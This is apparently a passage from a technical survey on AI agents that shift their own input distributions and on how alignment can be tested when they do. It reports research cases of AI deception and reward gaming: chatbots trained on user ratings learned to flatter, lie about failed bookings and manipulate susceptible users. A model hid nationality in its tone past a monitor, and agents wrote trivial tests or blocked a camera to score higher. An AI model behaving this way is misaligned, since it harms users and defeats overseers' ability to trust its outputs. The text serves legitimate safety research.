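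The best predictions for the current round are always 0 and 0. A learner that always makes them has an average loss of σ² + 1, summed over the two targets. A learner that always sets ŷ₂ just above 0.5 has an average loss of about 1.25 on the second target and none on the first, so it does better whenever σ² is more than 0.25. This resembles the coin example, where an exaggerated forecast made the coin more predictable, except that here the benefit comes a round later.

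A learner that follows the slope of its current loss will not find this. The slope with respect to ŷ₂ averages 2ŷ₂, which pushes the prediction back towards zero. It does not include the variance in the next round.

The test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
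| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting pays ½ more right away. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. If it cooperates with probability p each time, its average reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

The first p is the gain from past cooperation, and p/2 is the loss from cooperating now. A learner that takes its past moves as given counts only the loss and lowers p, while one that counts both terms raises p. Always defecting is therefore the only stable policy and always cooperating is the optimal one, in the sense those terms have for models that cause their own data.

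Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure, although it earns more, because the agents in this test are supposed to be *myopic*, meaning they optimize only the current reward. Changing the environment can improve only future rewards, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it. The test checks whether a training method that looks myopic really is.

### Why selection gives the game away

Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. For the prisoner's dilemma, the plain learner was REINFORCE with the weight on future rewards set to zero. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it.

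Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method that companies and researchers use to tune learning rates and similar settings. Many copies of a learner train in parallel. After every T steps, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly perturbs the settings. The individual learners were as myopic as before and the scoring rule was the same, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often failed. The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. (Evan Hubinger later published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment.)

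The outer procedure looks further ahead than the learners, but that cannot be the whole reason it fails the test, because agents also failed when T was 1 and selection used a single reward. In an example from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0, with selection after every move. One agent switches to defecting and earns ½, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next move the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected on the previous move. A move later both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace defectors with copies of cooperators.

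Selection favours cooperators here even if no learner plans ahead, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so is probably collecting the reward for it.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To test looking ahead, they replaced population-based training with an outer copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1. To test correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. The weight on future rewards was again zero, and the agent acted at random a tenth of the time.

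The Q-learner would defect if both previous moves were equally common, because defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But its previous move is usually the same as its current one. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn ½, and the estimate for defecting rises until the agent switches. Its previous move is then usually a defection, so defecting mostly earns −½, and the estimate falls until cooperating looks better again. The two estimates stayed close, at about −0.07, and the agent cooperated most of the time.

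This happened in three of the five runs the paper presents first, where the cooperation rate stayed at around 80% to 90%, and in ten of 30 runs overall. It persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. But the effect required the agent to start with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −½, and with its previous move initially set to "cooperate". Without these starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

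The Q-learning result is therefore fragile, but it is a counterexample to the natural assumption that short-sighted training needs an outer learning loop to produce far-sighted behaviour. When a commenter on the online post *Non-myopia stories* wrote that nobody had shown such behaviour without an outer loop, another commenter pointed to this experiment.

### Context swapping and the recommender

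Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves on to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection.

With swapping, an agent that cooperates loses ½, and the learner that inherits its copy of the environment gets the extra 1. Selection ranks learners against each other, so cooperating hurts an agent both by lowering its own reward and by raising a rival's. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain learners. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and T equal to 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learner passed in every run.

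Swapping did much less for the simulated news recommender, whose readers become more interested in whatever article they see at the top. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders with selection by accuracy every ten steps, and compared them with groups of 20 trained without selection. They ran 20 trials of each kind, with matching random seeds. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more in total, and changed the mix of readers faster.

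More accurate recommenders might cause more shift as a by-product, so Krueger and colleagues also compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders trained with selection caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive. The pattern supports this explanation, but the comparison pools all learners and time steps, and is less conclusive than the tests in which only one behaviour could earn the extra reward.

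Context swapping did not noticeably change the rate or extent of the shift in recommenders trained with selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the site start with the same readers but soon develop different audiences, so a recommender moved to another copy has to serve readers whose tastes it did not shape, and what counts as a good recommendation may differ there. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copies differ only in the previous move.

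Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), and swapping appeared to work at first. Readers' tastes drifted more slowly because the recommenders were learning more slowly. Later the swapped recommenders became more accurate and caused more drift. They also point out that a learner returns to the same copy after every full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

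### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings closely resembles a recommender that learns from clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Carroll and others later looked for similar behaviour in language models.

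Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what had got a thumbs up and less of what had got a thumbs down, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They used four settings:

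| Setting | Steps per conversation | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful habits in users who hoped for encouragement |
| Politics | 1 | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |
| Booking a trip | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |

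Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it as well.

In a further experiment on the therapy setting, only 2% of the users would reward a harmful answer. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them, and appropriate advice to everyone else. Some descriptions said outright that the user was gullible, but Williams and colleagues got the same result without telling the chatbot this.

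These experiments differ in how much the chatbot can change its own inputs. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation ends after one step, so the chatbot can please the rater but cannot affect what it sees next. In the advice setting, the user acts on the chatbot's first message, enjoys the result, and gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot gains by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, and all of their users were simulated. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where they expected manipulation to be worse. Training became unstable and the harm did not increase much, which they attributed to a weak training method.

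The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

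When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's results on those public tests were no different before and after training. In a test on randomly chosen users, about 98% of conversations would also be fine. Williams and colleagues note that finding the problem may require inspecting the chatbot's outputs on its training inputs, which outside evaluators usually do not have.

Work from 2025 gives clearer examples of a model gaining from its own effect on later inputs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks in which the model's first output becomes part of its second input. In a programming task, the model first wrote ten test cases and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward based on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that wrote correct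 but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. These models earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

In a loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the same finances in a more favourable or more doubtful tone depending on nationality, and then used that tone to decide. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed the model's decision.

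The model may not have hidden the information to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. Even so, the model made its own later input more informative in a way that a reader would be unlikely to notice.

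### Short-horizon training and its leaks

The most direct remedy is to train agents only on immediate rewards, so that training never rewards them for the later benefits of changing their environment. The 2020 tests show two ways this can fail. Selection across a population of agents restores the incentive to change the environment, and an algorithm that confuses the effects of its current action with those of its habits can restore it too. The selection can also happen outside the training code. A company that builds several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is also selecting for any effect on the audience that improves those figures.

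Other objections concern what training produces. The online post *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition, the way the trained system reasons. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent 1 point now and subtracts 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. If every agent in the sequence presses, each gets −9 points, compared with 0 if none presses. An agent that expects earlier versions of itself to reason as it does may therefore decide not to press, because if it refrains, they probably refrained too.

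Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Say the 10-point penalty falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. It will not press the button if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that it is past that point, even though it cares only about the current step. A myopic agent with a poor objective could also look far-sighted. For example, its mesa-objective might simply be not to press the button.

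Language models that learn to predict human text are protected in a different way, because people have already written the text and no prediction can change it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post, calls this training *consequence-blind*. Training does reward earlier computations in the network that help predict later words, but it does not reward a model for predicting a word just because the rest of the text would then be easier to predict. The protection weakens when training data include text written by the model or its predecessors.

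The prisoner's dilemma test could in principle show whether a language model is consequence-blind. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* (hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift), a proposal by one of the researchers behind the 2020 tests, explains why the result might be hard to interpret. The test evaluates learning algorithms, so a finished model must first learn the goal, for example from a prompt or through fine-tuning. A prompted model might cooperate only because the prompt led it to, or because it imitates people who plan ahead. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards would be more informative, but the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, and a capable model might recognise the test.

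### Causal diagrams

Engineers can also look for an incentive before training by drawing how an action can affect the score. A *causal influence diagram* has nodes for the agent's decisions, its score and other features of the world, with arrows for causal influence. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a feature if it could get a different score by controlling that feature separately from its other effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use a theorem that Everitt and others proved in 2021. A diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the feature, to the score.

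A news recommender's choice of article affects both whether the reader clicks now and the reader's tastes, which affect later clicks. The diagram therefore has a chain from the choice through the tastes to the score, which allows an incentive to control the tastes. If the score counted only the click on the current article, that chain would not exist and there would be no incentive to change the tastes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a chain from its choice to its score.

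The test is useful because it needs neither a trained system nor a precise model of people's tastes. In the terms of the 2020 paper, though, it identifies incentives that may be present, not whether a particular learning algorithm would reveal them. REINFORCE and Q-learning, for example, gave different results in the same environment. The diagram must also be right, because an engineer who leaves out an arrow will miss the incentive that runs along it.

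The cleaning robot example shows another limit. The robot affects its score by changing the dust, whether it sweeps the dust up or scatters it. Cutting that causal chain would remove its reason to scatter dust, but also its reason to clean.

### Objectives that ignore some effects

Sometimes the unwanted chain is separate from the wanted ones, as it may be with a reader's tastes. A *path-specific objective* scores an action only by the effects that reach the score along permitted chains. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, Z, for which it is hard to specify good outcomes and which is vulnerable to deliberate influence. They then score an action a by

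U(π, a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward when the agent does a and later follows policy π, while the delicate part develops as it would have done under some default action ā. A reader's tastes, for example, might follow the course they would have taken under random recommendations. The actual Z may still change, but the agent gets no credit for changing it.

In one small example, an agent fetches an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. A path-specific agent calculates rewards as though the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so it expects no reward from the short path and takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. The agent can thus respond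 to the person's position without having any reason to change it.

The designers could instead have added a penalty for pushing people into rivers. But they may not know which changes to a reader's political views to penalise, and the path-specific objective means they don't have to decide.

In the news simulation, the researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty by recommending well. They tried three estimates of how interests would naturally develop: holding them at their starting values, applying a simple rule for how they tend to change, and simulating a recommender that chose at random. All three slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The mix of readers changed about as much as before, as intended.

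Interests still drifted under the simulation's rules, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable. They suspect that political opinions are fairly stable, since people withstand influence from many directions, but they cannot prove it. If the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise that reader even with no incentive to do so.

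So removing a learner's incentive to change its inputs does not make the input distribution independent of the learner. The audience that a path-specific recommender ends up with still depends on its parameters, so a test on that audience also depends on the recommender.

The objective also requires an estimate of how Z would have changed under the default action. Experiments cannot in general identify effects on Z beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world would have gone. They also have to specify in advance which parts of the world are delicate, which may be the hardest task for an agent with many possible effects.

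### Approval in place of outcomes

Short-horizon training has an obvious cost for agents that need to plan. In the programming task, good tests are worth writing mostly because of the program that comes later, and a purely short-sighted agent gets no credit for that. The method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, has an overseer supply the foresight. After each step, the agent receives

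r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. The overseer may think many steps ahead, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state and current rewards, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. The agent trained this way therefore gains nothing by setting up an easy test in the first step or hiding information for the second.

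The experiments agree with the theorem. Models trained with MONA wrote better test cases, and their programs did better on the separate set of good tests, although their measured reward was lower. In the loan task, they scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions. MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training in both tasks, so better supervision does not explain these results. In a third environment, a grid world, a camera ended the episode when it detected a block falling into a hole. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

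The overseer's foresight has to be independent of outcomes, which is easy to get wrong. In one variation of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewriting. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it still learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy picked it up. The incentive to do this came back because the approval had become a measurement of consequences.

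MONA does not help with tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, so MONA would not stop a chatbot from learning to flatter in a single reply, as in the therapy setting. The method cannot remove tendencies that a model brings from earlier training, and it gives up strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited, but wanted to study it before much stronger systems needed it.

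Flattery may call for the opposite treatment. In 2025, Liang and others proposed showing overseers a simulation of an action's consequences before they rate it, since overseers are less likely to reward an answer that merely sounds good once they can see its results. MONA withholds this kind of information. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think withholding it is safer, and would deal with single-step tricks by improving the overseer's judgement. They argue that a trick within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many.

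## Testing alignment on inputs the agent cannot influence

Removing an agent's incentive to change its inputs does not fix the definition of alignment, because the agent may still change them. Engineers can instead change the test. In the score A(θ, D(θ)), the parameters θ determine both the actions under test and the inputs used to test them. If engineers replace D(θ) with a distribution P chosen independently of θ, then A(θ, P) is an ordinary test that is the same for every model.

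### Ways to choose the inputs

Let D(π) be the input distribution that policy π produces. Engineers could choose the test inputs in any of these ways:

- They pick a reference policy π_ref in advance and use the inputs it produces, which form a *reference distribution*. The score is A(θ, D(π_ref)).
- They state a class Π of policies, consider every distribution that some policy in the class could produce, and take the worst score, min_{π∈Π} A(θ, D(π)).
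- They pick a centre P_c, consider every distribution Q within a distance ρ of it, and take the worst score, min_{Q: d(Q, P_c) ≤ ρ} A(θ, Q).

In these formulas θ appears only as the model under test, so the test inputs do not depend on θ as long as nobody uses it to choose π_ref, Π, P_c or ρ.

The reference policy can be one with the highest possible score on the base objective, or it can be human behaviour, for which data often already exist, as with recorded driving. Using whatever an aligned agent would do as the reference would define "aligned" in terms of itself, as the 2020 definitions of intent alignment do.

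For the distance d, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_x Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if Q contains an input that P never does.

### The cleaning robot on fixed inputs

The dust-scattering robot goes wrong only on clean floors, so its score on any test is the share of the test's floors that are dusty. The table gives its score for test runs of ten steps.

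| Test inputs | One dusty room | Ten dusty rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those of an aligned robot that stays in the first room | 10% | 10% |
| Those of an aligned robot that moves on when it can | 10% | 100% |
| The worst that any policy could produce | 10% | 10% |
| The worst within a KL divergence of 0.11 from the first row | 0% | 0% |
| The worst within any finite KL divergence from the training inputs | 100% | 100% |

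In one room, nine of the aligned robot's ten inputs are clean floors, which expose the trained robot's fault. Scoring the robots on all ten inputs also ranks them correctly, because the clumsy robot acts correctly on eight of the nine clean floors and scores 90% overall.

With ten rooms, the reference is ambiguous. A robot that sweeps the first room and stays there ends every step with a clean floor, as does one that sweeps a new room each time, so both get the full base score. If the engineers happen to choose the robot that keeps moving, its inputs are all dusty and the trained robot passes. Taking the worst case over all policies avoids this problem because it includes the robot that stays in the first room. The worst case cannot fall below 10%, since the first floor is always dusty.

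When the test set contains all distributions within a radius ρ of a centre, the result depends heavily on the centre. If the centre is the training distribution, which has no clean floors, every distribution with clean floors is infinitely far away, and enlarging ρ doesn't help. The earth mover's distance does allow new inputs. If turning a dusty floor into a clean one counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.9 around the training distribution includes a test with 90% clean floors. But someone has to think of clean floors as a possible input and decide how far they are from dusty ones.

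### Reusing recorded data

Suppose the company has recorded the reference robot's inputs and wants to estimate how the trained robot would score on its own inputs. It can reweight the recorded data. Let p_own(x) and p_ref(x) be the frequencies of input x in the two robots' runs, and let L(x) = p_own(x)/p_ref(x). Then

Σ_x p_own(x) a(θ, x) = Σ_x p_ref(x) L(x) a(θ, x)

In one room, the trained robot's inputs are 50% dusty and 50% clean, and the reference robot's are 10% dusty and 90% clean. The ratio is therefore 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dusty floors and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for clean ones. The estimate is 0.1 × 5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0 = 0.5, which is the correct score.

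With the training data, the ratio is 0.5 for dusty floors and undefined (0.5/0) for clean floors. Leaving out the clean floors gives an estimate of 0.5 again, but only by luck, because a robot that met the same mix of floors and handled all of them correctly would get the same estimate, although its real score would be 100%. The ratios average 0.5 over the training data instead of 1, which is a sign that the data represent only half of the robot's inputs.

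Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same reweighting step to train agents against the worst true reward consistent with the reference data. They point out that where the reference frequency is zero, the data do not constrain the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. A cautious company with only the training data would likewise assume that the trained robot's behaviour on clean floors could be arbitrarily bad.

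According to Wang and Yang, a policy's error on its deployment inputs minus its error on the reference inputs equals the covariance between the ratio L and the error, provided that the reference data cover the deployment inputs. The trained robot's error is 50% on its own inputs and 90% on the reference inputs, so the covariance is −0.4. It is negative because the trained robot spends more of its time than the reference robot on floors that it handles well. The calculation applies to one fixed policy, so after retraining, the company would have to run or simulate the new robot to find new ratios.

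Reweighting therefore estimates the score that depends on the agent. The company can compute A(θ, D(π_ref)) without a ratio by showing the robot the recorded floors and noting what it does.

### Situations that only the tested agent creates

A reference distribution leaves out whatever the reference policy never encounters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a case where the omission matters. They compare a true reward with a *proxy*, a reward that is easier to specify and only approximates the true one. They call a proxy acceptable if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. The frequency of each pair of state s and action a under a policy π is its *occupancy measure*:

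μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ_t γᵗ 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}]

The bracket 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy is a model of human driving, and under it the two rewards agree well, since faster traffic means shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward was about −57,000, compared with −2,300 for the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a test on inputs from human driving gives almost no warning of this.

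The on-ramp problem is worse than the errors of an imitator that drifts off the expert's path. A low error rate on the expert's states limits the imitator's total loss, although the limit grows with the square of the task length. An agent that optimizes a different objective from the intended one may seek out states where the two objectives disagree.

Laidlaw and colleagues respond by keeping the agent close to the base policy. During training, they subtract a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures. In the traffic simulation, this raised the true reward to about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy's. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the occupancy penalty led to a true reward of −47,600. A penalty that compared only action probabilities led to −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. A policy that gives slightly less insulin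 each time than the base policy has nearly the same action probabilities, but it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Their guarantee requires that the agent never visit a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. The cleaning robot breaks this condition by scattering dust on a clean floor, which the reference robot never does. The reference test still catches this, because it needs only the clean floor as an input and the scattering is directly observable. Such a test would miss a flaw that appears only in states the reference robot never reaches. Keeping agents close to the base policy makes the test more relevant, but it also rules out good strategies that nobody has tried.

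Testing an agent on a reference policy's inputs can also miss a flaw if that policy behaves too consistently. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze where an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour. The best policy takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so an agent on either path can forget the signal and find the right goal from its location alone. Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then added ice that slid them from one path to the other. The agents' rewards dropped because they could no longer choose the right goal. An agent could cross to the other path in the original maze too, but the best policy never did, so an agent that forgets the signal once it is on a path would get a perfect score on that policy's inputs.

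### Which policies should count

Testing over a class of policies would catch that agent, because some policy in the class walks along the purple path after a green signal. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) defines the widest version, in which a distribution is *admissible* if any policy at all could produce it after some number of steps. An admissible distribution covers a single step, whereas the scores in the table average over a whole run. If a policy sweeps first, the cleaning robot's floor is certain to be clean at the second step, so the trained robot's worst score drops from 10% to 0%. In a world without randomness, some policy can reach any given reachable state with certainty, so a mistake in one reachable state is enough to give an otherwise perfect agent a score of 0%.

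Narrowing the class of policies can change whether a proxy reward counts as hackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a class Π if they rank some pair of policies in Π in opposite orders. In one of their examples, the true reward is one point each for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If every policy either always or never cleans a given room, the two functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

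Now add a policy that cleans only the attic, and does so nine times out of ten. It earns 0.9 from both functions. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 from the true reward and 0 from the proxy, so the rankings are now opposed. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all randomised policies, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A finite class leaves room for other harmless proxies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding a condition, which is that the policies' frequencies of states and actions must not all lie on one line.)

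So the engineers have to justify their choice of Π. Limiting Π to what the tested agent can do excludes situations that its actions would never produce, but it also lets θ help choose the inputs again, because capability is a property of θ. An agent that concealed an ability would then get an easier test. With abilities correctly identified, a robot that can open the front door would be tested on reaching the street, and one that can order supplies online would be tested on filling the building with boxes. Adding policies to Π can only lower the worst score or leave it the same, so a more capable agent would get a harder test, which seems right.

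The engineers could prevent this by including every sequence of commands that the hardware accepts. The class then no longer depends on θ, but it contains policies that nobody would deploy. Chen and Jiang measure how well a dataset covers a class by the largest ratio of any admissible frequency to the frequency in the data. For the reference robot's floors this ratio is 10, because of a policy that never sweeps and whose inputs are all dusty. Covering the trained robot takes a ratio of only 5. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes the same point with a choice between a good and a bad option. Data that mostly contain the good option are enough to find it, but covering every policy also requires plenty of data on the bad one.

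Full coverage may also be impossible. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which each choice leads to a new branch. With two options at each of 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 endpoints, and a policy can reach any one of them with certainty. Whatever data distribution the engineers choose, at least one endpoint has a frequency below one in a million. Chen and Jiang also show that the ratio between how often a policy reaches a situation and how often the data include it can stay small if the world has few underlying situations, even if each can look different in countless ways.

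*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shrinks the set by keeping only states that some policy reaches with probability at least δ. For these states, it gives an algorithm that collects data with a guaranteed limit on the ratio. Ignoring the other states is safe for the paper's purpose because no step can earn more than one point, so a very unlikely state hardly changes the expected total. In an alignment test, an unlikely state might be a catastrophe, so δ would have to be much smaller. The threshold also doesn't exclude the dusty floors left by the robot that never sweeps, because those states are easy to reach.

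A test across a very wide range of shifts measures an agent's knowledge as well as its aims. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent scoring close to the best possible across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent with the right objective but a poor causal model would therefore fail such a test.

### Minimax regret over levels

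Engineers can also fix the set of environments and leave the agent free to act within each one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which treats deployment as a mix of levels, compares two training objectives. If V(π; e) is the expected total reward of policy π in level e, the policy's *regret* there is its shortfall against the best policy for that level:

G(π; e) = max_{π′} V(π′; e) − V(π; e)

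Standard training raises the average of V over the training levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across levels. Using regret instead of reward matters when some levels are unsolvable. If no policy can reach the cheese in a maze, every policy gets zero reward there and therefore zero regret, so the maze no longer counts as the worst case.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and a proxy require different behavior in 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy then earns an average training reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best may produce this policy. Suppose also that the policy loses more than 0.5 reward in each level where the two goals differ. If deployment contains only such levels, its average loss is more than 0.5.

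Minimax regret rules this out. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, with zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of optimal therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and in any mixture of levels it meets in deployment.

The paper tests this on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training, so "go to the corner" works about as well as "go to the cheese". In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training levels usually have so many chests that every key is useful. In the corner and key mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal under standard training until the two goals led to different behavior in about 10% of the training levels. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough for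 it to learn the right goal.

The regret-based methods use a second program, the adversary, to find levels where the mouse's regret is high and train the mouse on them more often. In the corner mazes, the mouse learned the right goal under all of these methods when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. Training with the strongest adversary, which edited levels and had access to the best possible reward in each, was robust in all three kinds of maze for every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

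It did much worse without that knowledge. A practical version, which estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the mouse had ever obtained there, did worse than standard training in the key mazes. The mouse rarely got a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the mouse's regret looked small.

The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can produce, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. For the cleaning robot, regret is five points out of ten in the one-room building and zero in the building with ten dusty rooms. The adversary would therefore choose the one-room building, but only if the engineers had included it among the possible levels.

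### Sets that move with the model

A worst case over many distributions doesn't break the dependence if the set is centred on the data that the model itself causes. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use such a set:

U(θ) = {Q : d(Q, D(θ)) ≤ ρ}

Here D is the distribution map and d is a divergence from the same family as KL. The model trains on the worst distribution in the set, which gives more weight to the people it serves badly. Peet-Pare and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under conditions like those for ordinary retraining. The limit on how strongly the data can respond to the model is stricter if the worst-case distribution moves faster than the data.

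In the simulation, 80% of people belonged to one group and 20% to another, and no linear classifier could suit both. People also adjusted their features in response to the model. After 30 rounds of ordinary retraining, accuracy was about 90% for the majority and 54% for the minority. With the worst-case method, it was 69% to 74% for the majority and 66% to 67% for the minority, depending on how strongly people responded. The method made accuracy more equal between the groups but lowered it overall. These results are not evidence about whether a model would do well on data that another model had caused.

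Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, note that the 2022 paper does not show how close its stable model is to the performatively optimal one. They look for the optimum directly and allow for errors in the estimated map from a model's parameters θ to the data it causes, since engineers can only guess how people will respond. They consider every map whose output for each θ is within a KL divergence of ρ from the estimated map's output. If the true map is among these, a model's worst-case loss over them is an upper bound on its true performative risk. But each model's bound still depends on the data that model causes, so two models are still tested on different data.

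The cleaning robot's worst score depends on the distribution at the centre of the set. If the set contains the distributions with a KL divergence of up to 0.11 from the robot's own inputs, its worst score in the single room is about 27%, because some of those distributions have more clean floors than the robot met. In the ten dusty rooms the robot never meets a clean floor, so the set contains only its own inputs, and it scores 100% whatever the KL limit.

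## Testing alignment on the inputs the agent produces

Engineers can also accept that an agent influences its own test, and score it on whatever inputs it encounters. This requires no reference policy or list of possible worlds, and every test input is one that really arose. The dust-scattering robot shows the risk, since it scores 100% in the building with ten dusty rooms.

### Optimal behaviour in the process the agent meets

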